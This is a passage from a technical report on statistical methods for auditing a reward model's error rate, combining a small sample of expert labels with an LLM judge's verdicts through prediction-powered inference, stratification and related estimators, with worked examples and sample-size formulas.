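The predictions must also be fixed before the auditor sees the expert labels. If the auditor trains the judge on the 200 verdicts until it reproduces them all, every gap is zero, and the estimate is the judge's uncorrected average of about 20%, with a reported standard error of zero. Tuning the judge's instructions on the same labels causes a milder form of this problem. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points to a remedy by Zrnic and Candès, which splits the labels into parts and measures each part's gaps with a predictor trained only on the others. Mozer also warns that companies often update language models without notice. If one version of the judge scores the labelled pairs and another scores the rest, the measured gaps may not apply to the rest.

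### Variance and the tuning weight

The pool's average prediction is a known constant, so all the sampling error comes from the average gap. Leaving out the small correction for a finite pool, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the gaps divided by $n$. In the example, the gap is −1 for 9% of pairs and +1 for 4%, with an average of −0.05. Its variance is

$$0.09 + 0.04 - (-0.05)^2 = 0.1275$$

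The variance of the experts' verdicts alone is also 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore don't make the auditor's estimate more precise, although 87% of them are right. The judge is wrong on 13% of pairs and the reward model on 15%, so the judge's mistakes are about as hard to estimate from a sample as the reward model's.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this weakness in *PPI++*. Their version multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$. For an average, the estimate can be written as

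$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_s + \lambda\,(\bar f - \bar f_s)$$

where $\bar y_s$ and $\bar f_s$ are the averages in the expert sample. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI estimate. For any fixed weight, the term in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate remains unbiased. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\right]$$

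This is a parabola in $\lambda$ with its lowest point at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.11 - 0.15\times 0.20}{0.20\times 0.80} = \frac{0.08}{0.16} = 0.5$$

At half weight, the expression in brackets falls to 0.1275 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.0875. The standard error is 2.1 points, and 200 labels give the precision of about 291. Any weight between zero and twice the optimum lowers the variance. Full weight gives no gain here because it is exactly twice the optimum.

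The *PPI++* paper's formula for the optimal weight also divides by $1 + n/N$, where $N$ counts only the unlabelled items. With 200 labelled pairs and 9,800 unlabelled ones, the weight becomes 0.49. The estimate is the same, because the paper averages the predictions over the unlabelled pairs only, which makes the difference multiplied by the weight slightly larger.

The auditor has to estimate the weight from the expert labels. In the worked sample, the estimated weight is also 0.49. The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 17%, with a 95% interval of 11.8% to 22.2%. The sample contains 24% disagreements and the pool 20%, so the weighted estimate is 17% − 0.49 × (24% − 20%), or 15.0%, with an interval of 10.7% to 19.4%. PPI at full weight gives 13%, with an interval of 7.7% to 18.3%. Estimating the weight from the same labels introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

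Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than expert labels alone. This guarantee can fail in small samples, as the next section explains. They also simulated predictions by adding random noise to the true outcomes. When the noise was as large as the natural spread of the outcomes, tuned PPI was clearly more precise than both full-weight PPI and the labelled data alone. By the variance formula, full weight in this case gains nothing over the labelled data alone, while the best weight halves the variance. On satellite data about deforestation in 1,596 regions of the Amazon, tuned and untuned PPI performed alike when few regions had labels. As the labelled share grew, untuned PPI became worse than the labels alone, while tuned PPI was better than both.

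### The same estimators in survey sampling

Survey statisticians had these formulas in the 1970s. Mozer shows that PPI for an average is algebraically identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, and its weight $\lambda$ is the slope from a regression of the true outcome on the prediction. Survey statisticians call such methods model-assisted because a model improves precision while the random sample guarantees validity.

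Chaganty and colleagues had also applied the idea to language systems in 2018, under the name control variates. They proved that no unbiased estimator using the same automatic score has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. They pointed out that the automatic score must cover many more items than the human labels do. If the judge had compared only the 200 labelled pairs, the auditor would not know its average prediction over the whole pool, which is needed to adjust the estimate from the expert labels.

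The two traditions differ in their target quantity. Survey sampling usually treats the pool as fixed, as this audit does. PPI treats it as a sample from a larger population, so its interval covers the error rate on future data of the same kind. In the example, the broader target raises the standard error only from 2.09 to 2.10 points. According to Mozer, PPI's own contributions include a general method for estimating other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and easy-to-use software.

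### Why a yes-or-no label gives the same result as stratification

The variance of 0.0875 equals the variance under proportional stratification. When the cheap label is a yes or a no, the best prediction of an error can take only two values, here 55% for a disagreement pair and 5% for an agreement pair. A straight line fits both values exactly, and its slope, 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50, is the optimal weight. PPI++ therefore removes the variance between the two groups and leaves the variance within them.

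When the weight is estimated from the sample, as 26/48 − 8/152, the result also matches the post-stratified estimate of 15.04%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels, optimally tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard large-sample method can reach with the same information and a random set of human labels.

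PPI therefore gives no further gain if the expert sample is already stratified by the judge's verdict, because the predictions are constant within each stratum and cancel out of the formula. Neyman quotas do better than PPI++ on a random sample, with an effective sample size of 340 compared with 291, because they also change which pairs the experts see.

PPI is more useful when the predictor is a graded score, because the auditor doesn't have to bin the score. But using a single weight assumes that the error rate rises linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with a three-level rating and varied how much true quality rose between the second and third levels. When the steps between levels were equal, all the corrected methods gave intervals of about the same width. As the steps became less equal, all of them kept valid coverage, but PPI++ gave wider intervals than methods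 that estimated a separate average for each level or fitted a smooth curve. With only 200 expert labels, the auditor should use few levels, for the same reason that there should be few strata.

### Choosing the predictor

Any number that exists for every pair and doesn't depend on the expert labels can serve as the predictor. It improves precision only if it separates pairs with errors from pairs without them.

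The reward model's own choices can't help predict its errors, because treating them as correct makes the predicted error zero for every pair. The correction then equals the error rate measured from the expert labels, so the estimate is the same as one from a simple random sample of those labels. The size of the score difference is more informative, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a predicted chance of error. This prediction reflects the preferences in the training data rather than doctors' judgment, but the correction removes the resulting bias.

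*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on five image classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in its answer to predict whether the answer was right. The effective sample size was about 50% larger than the number of labels. Tuning the weight made little difference, probably because the classifiers' confidence predicted their accuracy well. A reward model's score differences may be much less reliable on specialist questions. Suppose the 3,000 pairs with the smallest differences had an error rate of 30%, and the other 7,000 had an error rate of 8.6%. Using this split as the predictor would remove only 8% of the variance, so 200 labels would give the same precision as 216 labels without the predictor.

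A judge's reported probabilities can provide a finer predictor than its verdict alone. They can also predict quantities other than the error rate, such as the severity of errors. If the judge gives a pair a 2% chance of a dangerous error with weight 100 and a 10% chance of an ordinary error with weight 1, the predicted severity is 2.1. The auditor averages these predictions over the pool and corrects the average using the severities that experts assign.

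Lay labels can serve as predictions too, but collecting them for 10,000 pairs may be expensive. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper arrangement, called a cascade, in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose experts label 200 pairs, lay raters label those 200 and a separate random 2,000, and the judge labels the whole pool. With $\ell$ for the error that the lay verdict implies, and separate weights $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, the estimate is

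$$\underbrace{\overline{(y-\lambda \ell)}}_{200\text{ pairs}} + \underbrace{\overline{(\lambda \ell-\lambda' f)}}_{2{,}000\text{ pairs}} + \underbrace{\overline{\lambda' f}}_{10{,}000\text{ pairs}}$$

The lay labels and the judge's verdicts each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel on average. The expert labels correct errors in the lay labels, which in turn correct errors in the judge's verdicts.

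An auditor can also combine several judges by giving each its own weight. If two judges each have a correlation $\rho$ with the true errors, and their predictions have a correlation $r$ with each other, the best combination removes a share $2\rho^2/(1+r)$ of the variance. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.56 and removes 31%. Adding a second judge of the same quality would raise this to 42% if $r$ were 0.5 (an effective sample size of 344), but only to 35% if $r$ were 0.8 (an effective sample size of 307). Judges often make the same mistakes, so it is safer to plan for the smaller gain.

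MultiPPI, a method from Cowen-Breen and colleagues, also sets how much of a budget to spend on each rater. In their tests on language-model evaluation, it used mainly cheap raters when the budget was small and added better, more expensive ones as the budget grew. The best division depends on how strongly the raters' scores correlate, which the auditor has to estimate from a first batch of labels or from earlier data.

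### Separate corrections for separate strata

A single correction for the whole pool gives a valid overall error rate, but it can leave comparisons between parts of the pool biased. Suppose the judge overstates the error rate by 8 points on questions about drug dosage and by 2 points on the rest, and each group makes up half of the pool. The overall correction of −5 points, applied to both groups, leaves the difference between them wrong by 6 points, and more expert labels don't reduce this bias. Mozer derives the result for treatment and control groups in an experiment, where estimating the correction separately in each group removes the bias.

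Separate corrections can also improve the overall estimate. In stratified PPI, which Fisch and colleagues developed, each stratum has its own expert sample, correction and weight:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\left[\bar y_h + \lambda_h\,(\bar F_h - \bar f_h)\right]$$

Here $\bar F_h$ is the average prediction over all pairs in stratum $h$, and $\bar y_h$ and $\bar f_h$ are averages over its labelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues show that when estimating an average, this estimator's large-sample variance is at most that of ordinary PPI++. The variance reduction is largest when the judge is much better in some strata than in others.

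Suppose the example pool divides into two topics of 5,000 pairs, each with 1,000 disagreements and an error rate of 15%, but the judge is worse at dosage:

| | Dosage | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among disagreements | 40% | 70% |
| Error rate among agreements | 8.75% | 1.25% |
| Best weight for the judge | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Variance that remains | 0.112 | 0.052 |

With 100 labels in each topic, the average remaining variance is 0.082, compared with 0.0875 for a single weight. The effective sample size rises from 291 to 311.

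The auditor can gain more by changing the quotas. Neyman's rule still applies, but it should use the standard deviation of the gaps after weighting instead of the standard deviation of the errors. Ordinary Neyman allocation would split the labels evenly because the error rate is the same in both topics. The gaps vary more in dosage, however, so the best split is about 119 labels for dosage and 81 for the rest, which raises the effective sample size to 323. These gains are modest, and each extra stratum requires estimating another weight from fewer labels.

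### Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have another way to correct a cheap test, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It uses the test's sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the judge flags 1,100 of the reward model's 1,500 errors by disagreeing, a sensitivity of 73.3%, and agrees with 7,600 of its 8,500 correct choices, a specificity of 89.4%. If the true error rate is $\theta$, the sensitivity $q_1$ and the specificity $q_0$, the share of pairs that the judge flags is

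$$\bar f = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar f + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.894 - 1}{0.627} = 15\%$$

If the auditor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, this would give the pool's error rate almost exactly without any new expert labels. But the auditor has to estimate both from expert labels, and dividing by 0.627 magnifies the sampling errors. This denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

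When the same random sample provides the expert labels, Rogan-Gladen is algebraically the PPI++ formula with a weight of $1/J$. Fiedler (2026) derives this link in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the example, the weight is 1.59, more than three times the optimum:

| Method | Weight on judge | Estimate from the worked sample | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
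| Expert labels only | 0 | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.5 | 15.0% | 2.1 | 291 |
| PPI | 1 | 13.0% | 2.5 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.59 | 10.7% | 3.7 | 91 |

The disagreement rate in the worked sample is 4 points too high. Rogan-Gladen treats the whole surplus as extra true errors in the sample, so it lowers the estimate by more than 6 points. PPI++ lowers it by 2 points, because its adjustment reflects that only about half of disagreements are errors.

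Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) favour different methods. Chen and colleagues favour PPI++. They prove that when the expert labels are a random sample, Rogan-Gladen has a higher large-sample variance than even untuned PPI, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, revealing a random 10% of the votes at a time. The average width of the 90% interval for a chatbot's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would give a width of about 25 points. PPI++ therefore gave narrower intervals than the other corrections, but no narrower than ignoring the judge would.

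Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) favour Rogan-Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, while acknowledging that its variance can be higher. They also derive a condition for when it is more precise than using the same labels for a direct human evaluation. At an error rate of 15%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 91% on both to meet that condition. None of the seven judges they tested on human chatbot preferences met it, though stronger models came closer, and GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In their simulations with 200 human labels, the intervals had close to 95% coverage, but the main test used 100 items of each true type. An auditor can't select 100 errors before labelling, and a random sample of 200 from the example pool would contain only about 30.

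### When the expert labels come from another pool

Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan-Gladen applies when the expert labels come from a different pool. PPI assumes that the average gap is the same in both pools. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same, while the error rate may change. Suppose that a year later the auditor reuses the 200 labels from the example. The reward model's error rate has risen to 25%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so it now flags 26.3% of pairs. On average, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 25%, PPI gives 21.3% and PPI++ gives 18.1%. PPI++ does worse than PPI because its lower weight keeps it closer to the old error rate. But Rogan-Gladen's standard error is 4.3 points, so its typical miss is only slightly smaller than PPI's, which is about 4.5 points including bias.

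The assumption of constant sensitivity is doubtful when the reward model changes, because the judge's sensitivity depends on how many errors it shares with the reward model. Suppose a new reward model also has an error rate of 15% but shares more of the judge's mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.17. The judge then flags only 13.5% of pairs, and Rogan-Gladen with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an error rate of 4.7%. PPI with the old correction gives 8.5%, which is also far too low. A new random sample of expert labels would make PPI unbiased again.

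Fiedler observed a failure of this kind when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Rogan-Gladen with one shared set of human labels estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly favoured Gemma but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points. Across two judges and two label budgets, three of its four biology intervals excluded the true difference. The PPI++ estimates were similar for both judges, which would fit an unlucky draw of labelled questions, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is weak.

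Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before reusing one model's labels for another. That check is not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared Rogan-Gladen estimate still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Checking J also requires expert labels for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing labels.

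## How much cheap labels can save, and when they do harm

The judge in the example compared 10,000 pairs of answers, and its verdicts were worth 91 extra expert labels. The gain depends mainly on how closely its verdicts correlate with the experts' verdicts, so a better judge could be worth several hundred labels and a worse one almost none. An auditor with a rough estimate of that correlation from earlier audits can work out in advance how many labels to buy.

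### The squared-correlation rule

Let $\rho$ be the correlation across the pool between the predicted error and the expert's verdict on whether the reward model is wrong. With the best weight, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

For a given precision, using the judge therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share $\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.56, so the audit needs 31% fewer expert labels, and each one contributes as much precision as 1.46 labels would without the judge.

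Because the saving is the square of the correlation, moderate correlations save little. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25%, and saving 90% takes a correlation of 0.95. A negative correlation saves as many labels as a positive one of the same size, since a judge that is reliably wrong is still informative.

Disagreement among experts also limits the correlation, because no judge can predict which of two doctors who disagree will label a pair. In the crowd judgments that Chaganty and colleagues collected, disagreement caused nearly half of the variance, so even a perfect predictor of the average verdict would have reduced the number of labels needed by only about half.

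### Planning the number of labels

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn the rule into a sample-size formula. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Let $\Delta$ be the difference to detect and $S = \Delta/(1.96+0.84)$, which corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, experts alone need $\sigma^2/S^2$ labels. If $N$ further pairs have only cheap labels, the auditor needs

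$$n = \frac{\sigma^2 - S^2N + \sqrt{(\sigma^2 - S^2N)^2 + 4S^2N\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}}{2S^2}$$

expert labels, which is close to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2/S^2$ when $N$ is large.

Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of 10% and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 15%. It needs 401 labels without the judge and 279 with it. With its budget of 200 labels, the chance of detection is 51% without the judge and 66% with it. An auditor who wants a specific margin of error rather than a test can set $S$ to that margin divided by 1.96. A margin of 4 points requires 307 labels without the judge and 213 with it.

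For yes-or-no verdicts, the auditor can calculate the correlation from the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the error rate $p$ and the share of pairs $\bar f$ that the judge flags:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p\,(q_1-\bar f)^2}{(1-p)\,\bar f(1-\bar f)}$$

The judge is much less useful when errors are rare. If the reward model's error rate were 1% and the judge kept its sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 89%, it would raise 14 false alarms for every error it caught and save only 4% of the labels. Chen, Guo and Li had this problem with skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best image model distinguished melanoma from the other images fairly well but reduced the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. When they estimated average blood pressure, a model based on age, sex, race and body measurements reduced the labels from 187 to 142.

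A small pool of cheap labels also limits the saving. One study compared the shares of two types of pancreatic cell using a model that explained 97% of the variance. By the simple rule, this should have cut the number of labels needed from 785 to about 24, but the formula gave 325 because only 500 other cells had predictions. In general, the fraction of expert labels saved is $\rho^2N/(n+N)$, where $n$ is the number of expert labels and $N$ is the number of other items with cheap labels. Ten cheap labels for each expert label therefore achieve 91% of the possible saving, and the report's running example has 49.

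The formula gives the right number of labels only if the guess at $\rho^2$ is accurate. If the auditor assumes $\rho^2$ is 0.31 but it is actually 0.15, the 279 labels give 72% power instead of 80%.

### A ceiling of twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that under certain conditions cheap labels can at most double the value of the expert labels, however many of them the auditor collects. The theorem has four premises:

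- Each output is right or wrong by the experts' standard, and the judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- Experts label a random sample, and the judge labels as many outputs as the auditor likes.
- The estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

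The proof starts from the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. For yes-or-no verdicts on a random sample, the bound equals the variance of PPI++ at its best weight, so no unbiased method can save more than $\rho^2$. The condition on the judge's accuracy limits $\rho^2$ to at most one half.

A simple case shows where the one half comes from. Suppose the reward model errs on a share $e$ of pairs, and the judge makes as many mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches every error, so that all its mistakes are false alarms. Half of its flags are then wrong, and the squared correlation is $(1-2e)/(2-2e)$, which approaches one half as $e$ approaches zero. At an error rate of 15% it is 0.41, so each expert label is worth 1.7 expert labels used without the judge.

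By this theorem, if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the reward model does, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels give at most the precision of 400 expert labels alone. The example narrowly misses this condition, because the judge is right on 87% of pairs and the reward model on 85%. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's labels multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most $2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's number of mistakes divided by the reward model's. Here $\varepsilon$ is 13/15, so the limit is 2.31 instead of 2.

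They also prove a version for graded predictions, which restores the factor-of-two limit. It replaces the judge's yes or no with the true chance that the reward model is wrong, which is 55% when the judge disagrees with it and 5% when the judge agrees. These predictions give the correct outcome an average probability of 82.5%. This is below the reward model's 85% accuracy, so PPI++ can at most double the effective number of labels. The actual gain of 1.46 is well below either bound.

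### Why a high agreement rate guarantees little

The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes as well as how many. A judge that always chose the same response as the reward model would agree with the experts on 85% of pairs in the example but save nothing. Throughout the table, the judge makes 1,300 mistakes and is right on 87% of pairs.

| False alarms | Missed errors | Pairs flagged | Value of 200 labels |
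|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0 | 2,800 | 366 |
| 900 (the example) | 400 | 2,000 | 291 |
| 0 | 1,300 | 200 | 226 |

An unbiased judge doesn't guarantee a gain either. If the judge flagged a random 15% of pairs, its average would match the true error rate exactly, but its verdicts would be unrelated to the errors. To know that the average was right, the auditor would have to estimate the judge's bias from expert labels, which here is as hard as estimating the error rate directly.

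Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging the agreement rates on correct and incorrect outputs instead. This balanced rate is 81% in the example, which corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.63. They prove that $\rho^2$ lies between $4p(1-p)J^2$ and $J$, so the saving here is between 20% and 63%. In their experiments, $\rho^2$ was usually much closer to the lower limit.

Agreement rates are even less informative when an auditor uses a judge's raw verdicts to rank models. A judge that agrees with experts 87% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 13 points, and this bias can differ between models. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded ten leading models on the exam benchmark MMLU, the resulting ranking was badly wrong. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but erred at random, kept the order nearly intact.

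### Ways past the ceiling

The maximum saving is larger when the judge is much more accurate than the reward model. If the judge in the example were right on 95% of the reward model's errors and 95% of its correct choices, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels would give the same precision as 635 expert labels alone. A judge is most likely to be much more accurate when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. But a judge and a reward model do the same task, comparing two answers, so the judge probably needs an advantage such as access to medical references.

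Dorner and colleagues found such large gains only when strong models judged much weaker ones. With yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, the best possible gain was below a factor of two, often far below, except when the model being evaluated was Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the gain, to slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer models because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

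The theorem also assumes random sampling. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some strata, where the gain could exceed a factor of two. This was rare when Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU as strata. The gain did not exceed two in any subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but it did in six when the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged GPT-4. Changing the target can matter far more. In the earlier comparison of two closely matched reward models, 200 targeted labels were as useful as 1,730 untargeted ones.

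### The cost of estimating the weight

The squared-correlation rule assumes that the auditor knows the best weight for the judge. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what it costs to estimate the weight from the expert labels. If verdicts and predictions follow bell curves, PPI++ is more precise than expert labels alone only when

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. Below these thresholds, the error in the estimated weight adds more variance than the judge removes.

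Using the same labels to choose the weight and measure the uncertainty causes a more serious problem. The chosen weight is the one that makes the estimated variance smallest in that sample. The usual formula treats this weight as fixed, so the reported interval is never wider than the one from expert labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) ran a similar check on simulated comparisons of two equally good systems. With 20 labels, a test that should have raised false alarms in 5% of runs raised them in 7% to 12%. The rate returned to about 5% when they gave the test the true variances.

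In cross-fitting, the auditor splits the labels at random into two halves, estimates the weight from one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The estimate is exactly unbiased because neither weight depends on the labels it is applied to. But each weight comes from only half the labels, which raises the threshold to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200. If the judge is useless, cross-fitting increases the variance by a factor of $1+2/(n-2)$, which is an increase of 11% with 20 labels and 1% with 200.

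Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance for cross-fitted PPI++ that doesn't assume bell curves. By this formula, 200 labels in the example are worth 279, so estimating the weight loses 12 of the 91 extra labels. With 20 labels, the standard error is 8.0 points with or without the judge, even though the judge's correlation of 0.56 is well above the bell-curve threshold. An auditor with 200 labels could also lose the whole gain by estimating a separate weight in each of ten strata.

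For a judge that only answers yes or no, post-stratification works better than cross-fitting. It uses every label, makes 200 of them worth about 288 in the example, and calculates the uncertainty from the variance within each group. Cross-fitting is more useful for graded scores, or when the auditor wants to train the predictor itself on the expert labels. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing predictor in this way and weights the original predictions and the learned correction separately, so that a bad correction can get a weight near zero. Its guarantee that this does no harm holds only for large samples. For estimating averages, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) instead proposes training the predictor once on all the labels, then enlarging the estimated variance to allow for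 the reuse.

### Measured savings

Savings on real human judgments have mostly been smaller than the 31% in the example. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using reward models and GPT-4 as the cheap judges. It averaged the savings over all pairs of chatbots with at least 100 human votes.

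| Cheap judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models only on votes about chatbots other than the one under evaluation, so the gain carried over to a chatbot that the judge had not seen in training. Even in the best result, 200 labels were equivalent to only 266. The researchers also drew 1,000 samples at each budget and found that the squared correlation predicted the actual saving almost perfectly. An auditor with a few hundred labels from an earlier audit can therefore check whether a judge is worth using.

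Cheap scores may help less in comparing two systems than in measuring one. Gao and colleagues studied 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six machine-translation datasets. The metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for the difference between two systems' scores on the same sentence. Even a correlation of 0.25 reduces the number of human labels needed by only 6%. Good metrics such as MetricX narrowed the confidence intervals much more than BLEU, an older word-overlap score. Correcting the scores with human labels was essential, because intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

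Scoring both systems on the same sentences was still the better design. Gao and colleagues calculated that using separate sets of sentences would raise the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset, even with the metrics.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports a larger gain in product search, when estimating the share of relevant products among the top four results. People had labelled the results of 30 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged those of another 60,000. Adding Sonnet's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which would otherwise have taken about 48 human-labelled queries, so the method saved 38% of them. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced the error to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 human-labelled queries. In a live search system, the method used 100 human labels and 8,400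 cheap ones to rank three versions in an order that a test on customers later confirmed. This is weak evidence for the method, because a random guess would be right one time in six.

Judging 60,000 queries with Sonnet cost 946 dollars, or about 51 dollars for each of the 18 or so extra queries the judgments were worth. An expert verdict costs about 42 dollars at the rate assumed earlier. Haiku's judgments cost 79 dollars, or about 8 dollars per extra query. But Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. At that size, Sonnet would cost about 47 dollars in total, or less than 3 dollars per extra query.

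## Active selection of individual audit items

The methods so far use the judge's verdicts either to divide the pool into groups before sampling or to adjust the estimate afterwards. Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024) introduced in *Active Statistical Inference*, does both item by item. It sets each pair's probability of going to an expert based on how uncertain the prediction for that pair is, then uses the expert labels to correct the predictions.

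### Selecting for measurement and for training

Active selection comes from active learning, but the best items for training a model are often not the best ones for an audit. Suppose doctors split evenly on pairs that compare treating with waiting. Once a model has learned that the chance is 50%, more labels on such pairs barely improve the model. In an audit, the label on each of these pairs is still as unpredictable as a coin toss, so they add more to the variance of the estimate than any others and should get more labels. An audit also needs a known chance of selection for every pair, so it can't just take the top of a ranking, as training can.

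Kossen and colleagues (2022) observed this conflict when they measured the error of an image classifier trained on handwritten digits without any sevens. They selected test images with BALD, a standard active-learning score for how much a label would teach a model. The weighted estimate of the classifier's error then had such high variance that it was no better than one from a random sample. Of the selection rules they tried with weights, only sampling in proportion to the predicted loss avoided the problem.

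### The estimator and the square-root rule

Let $f_i$ be the predicted error for pair $i$ and $\pi_i$ its chance of going to an expert. The computer tosses a biased coin for each pair, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the pair goes to an expert and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + (y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

This is the PPI estimate with each gap weighted by the inverse of the pair's selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased however bad the predictions are. If every pair has the same chance of selection, it reduces to ordinary PPI.

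For a fixed pool, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)$$

Zrnic and Candès add a term because the pool is a sample from a larger population. The term is tiny here and does not depend on the selection rule.

The best probabilities follow from the argument behind Neyman allocation. With a budget of $n$ labels, the $\pi_i$ must add up to $n$, and the variance is lowest when $(y_i-f_i)^2/\pi_i^2$ is the same for every pair, which makes $\pi_i$ proportional to the size of the gap. The auditor can't know a gap before the expert has labelled the pair. The best achievable rule therefore uses the expected squared gap, given everything known about the pair, $x_i$:

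$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{E\left[(y_i-f_i)^2 \mid x_i\right]}$$

If the predictions are calibrated, the expected squared gap is $f_i(1-f_i)$. In the example, the calibrated predictions are 0.55 for a disagreement pair and 0.05 for an agreement pair, so the square roots of $f_i(1-f_i)$ are 0.497 and 0.218. With a budget of 200 labels, each disagreement pair has a 3.6% chance of selection and each agreement pair has a 1.6% chance, which gives 73 and 127 labels on average. These averages match the Neyman quotas because the square root of $f_i(1-f_i)$ is the standard deviation within the stratum. With a single yes-or-no signal, active inference therefore has no benefit over a stratified sample, which has the advantage of a fixed number of labels.

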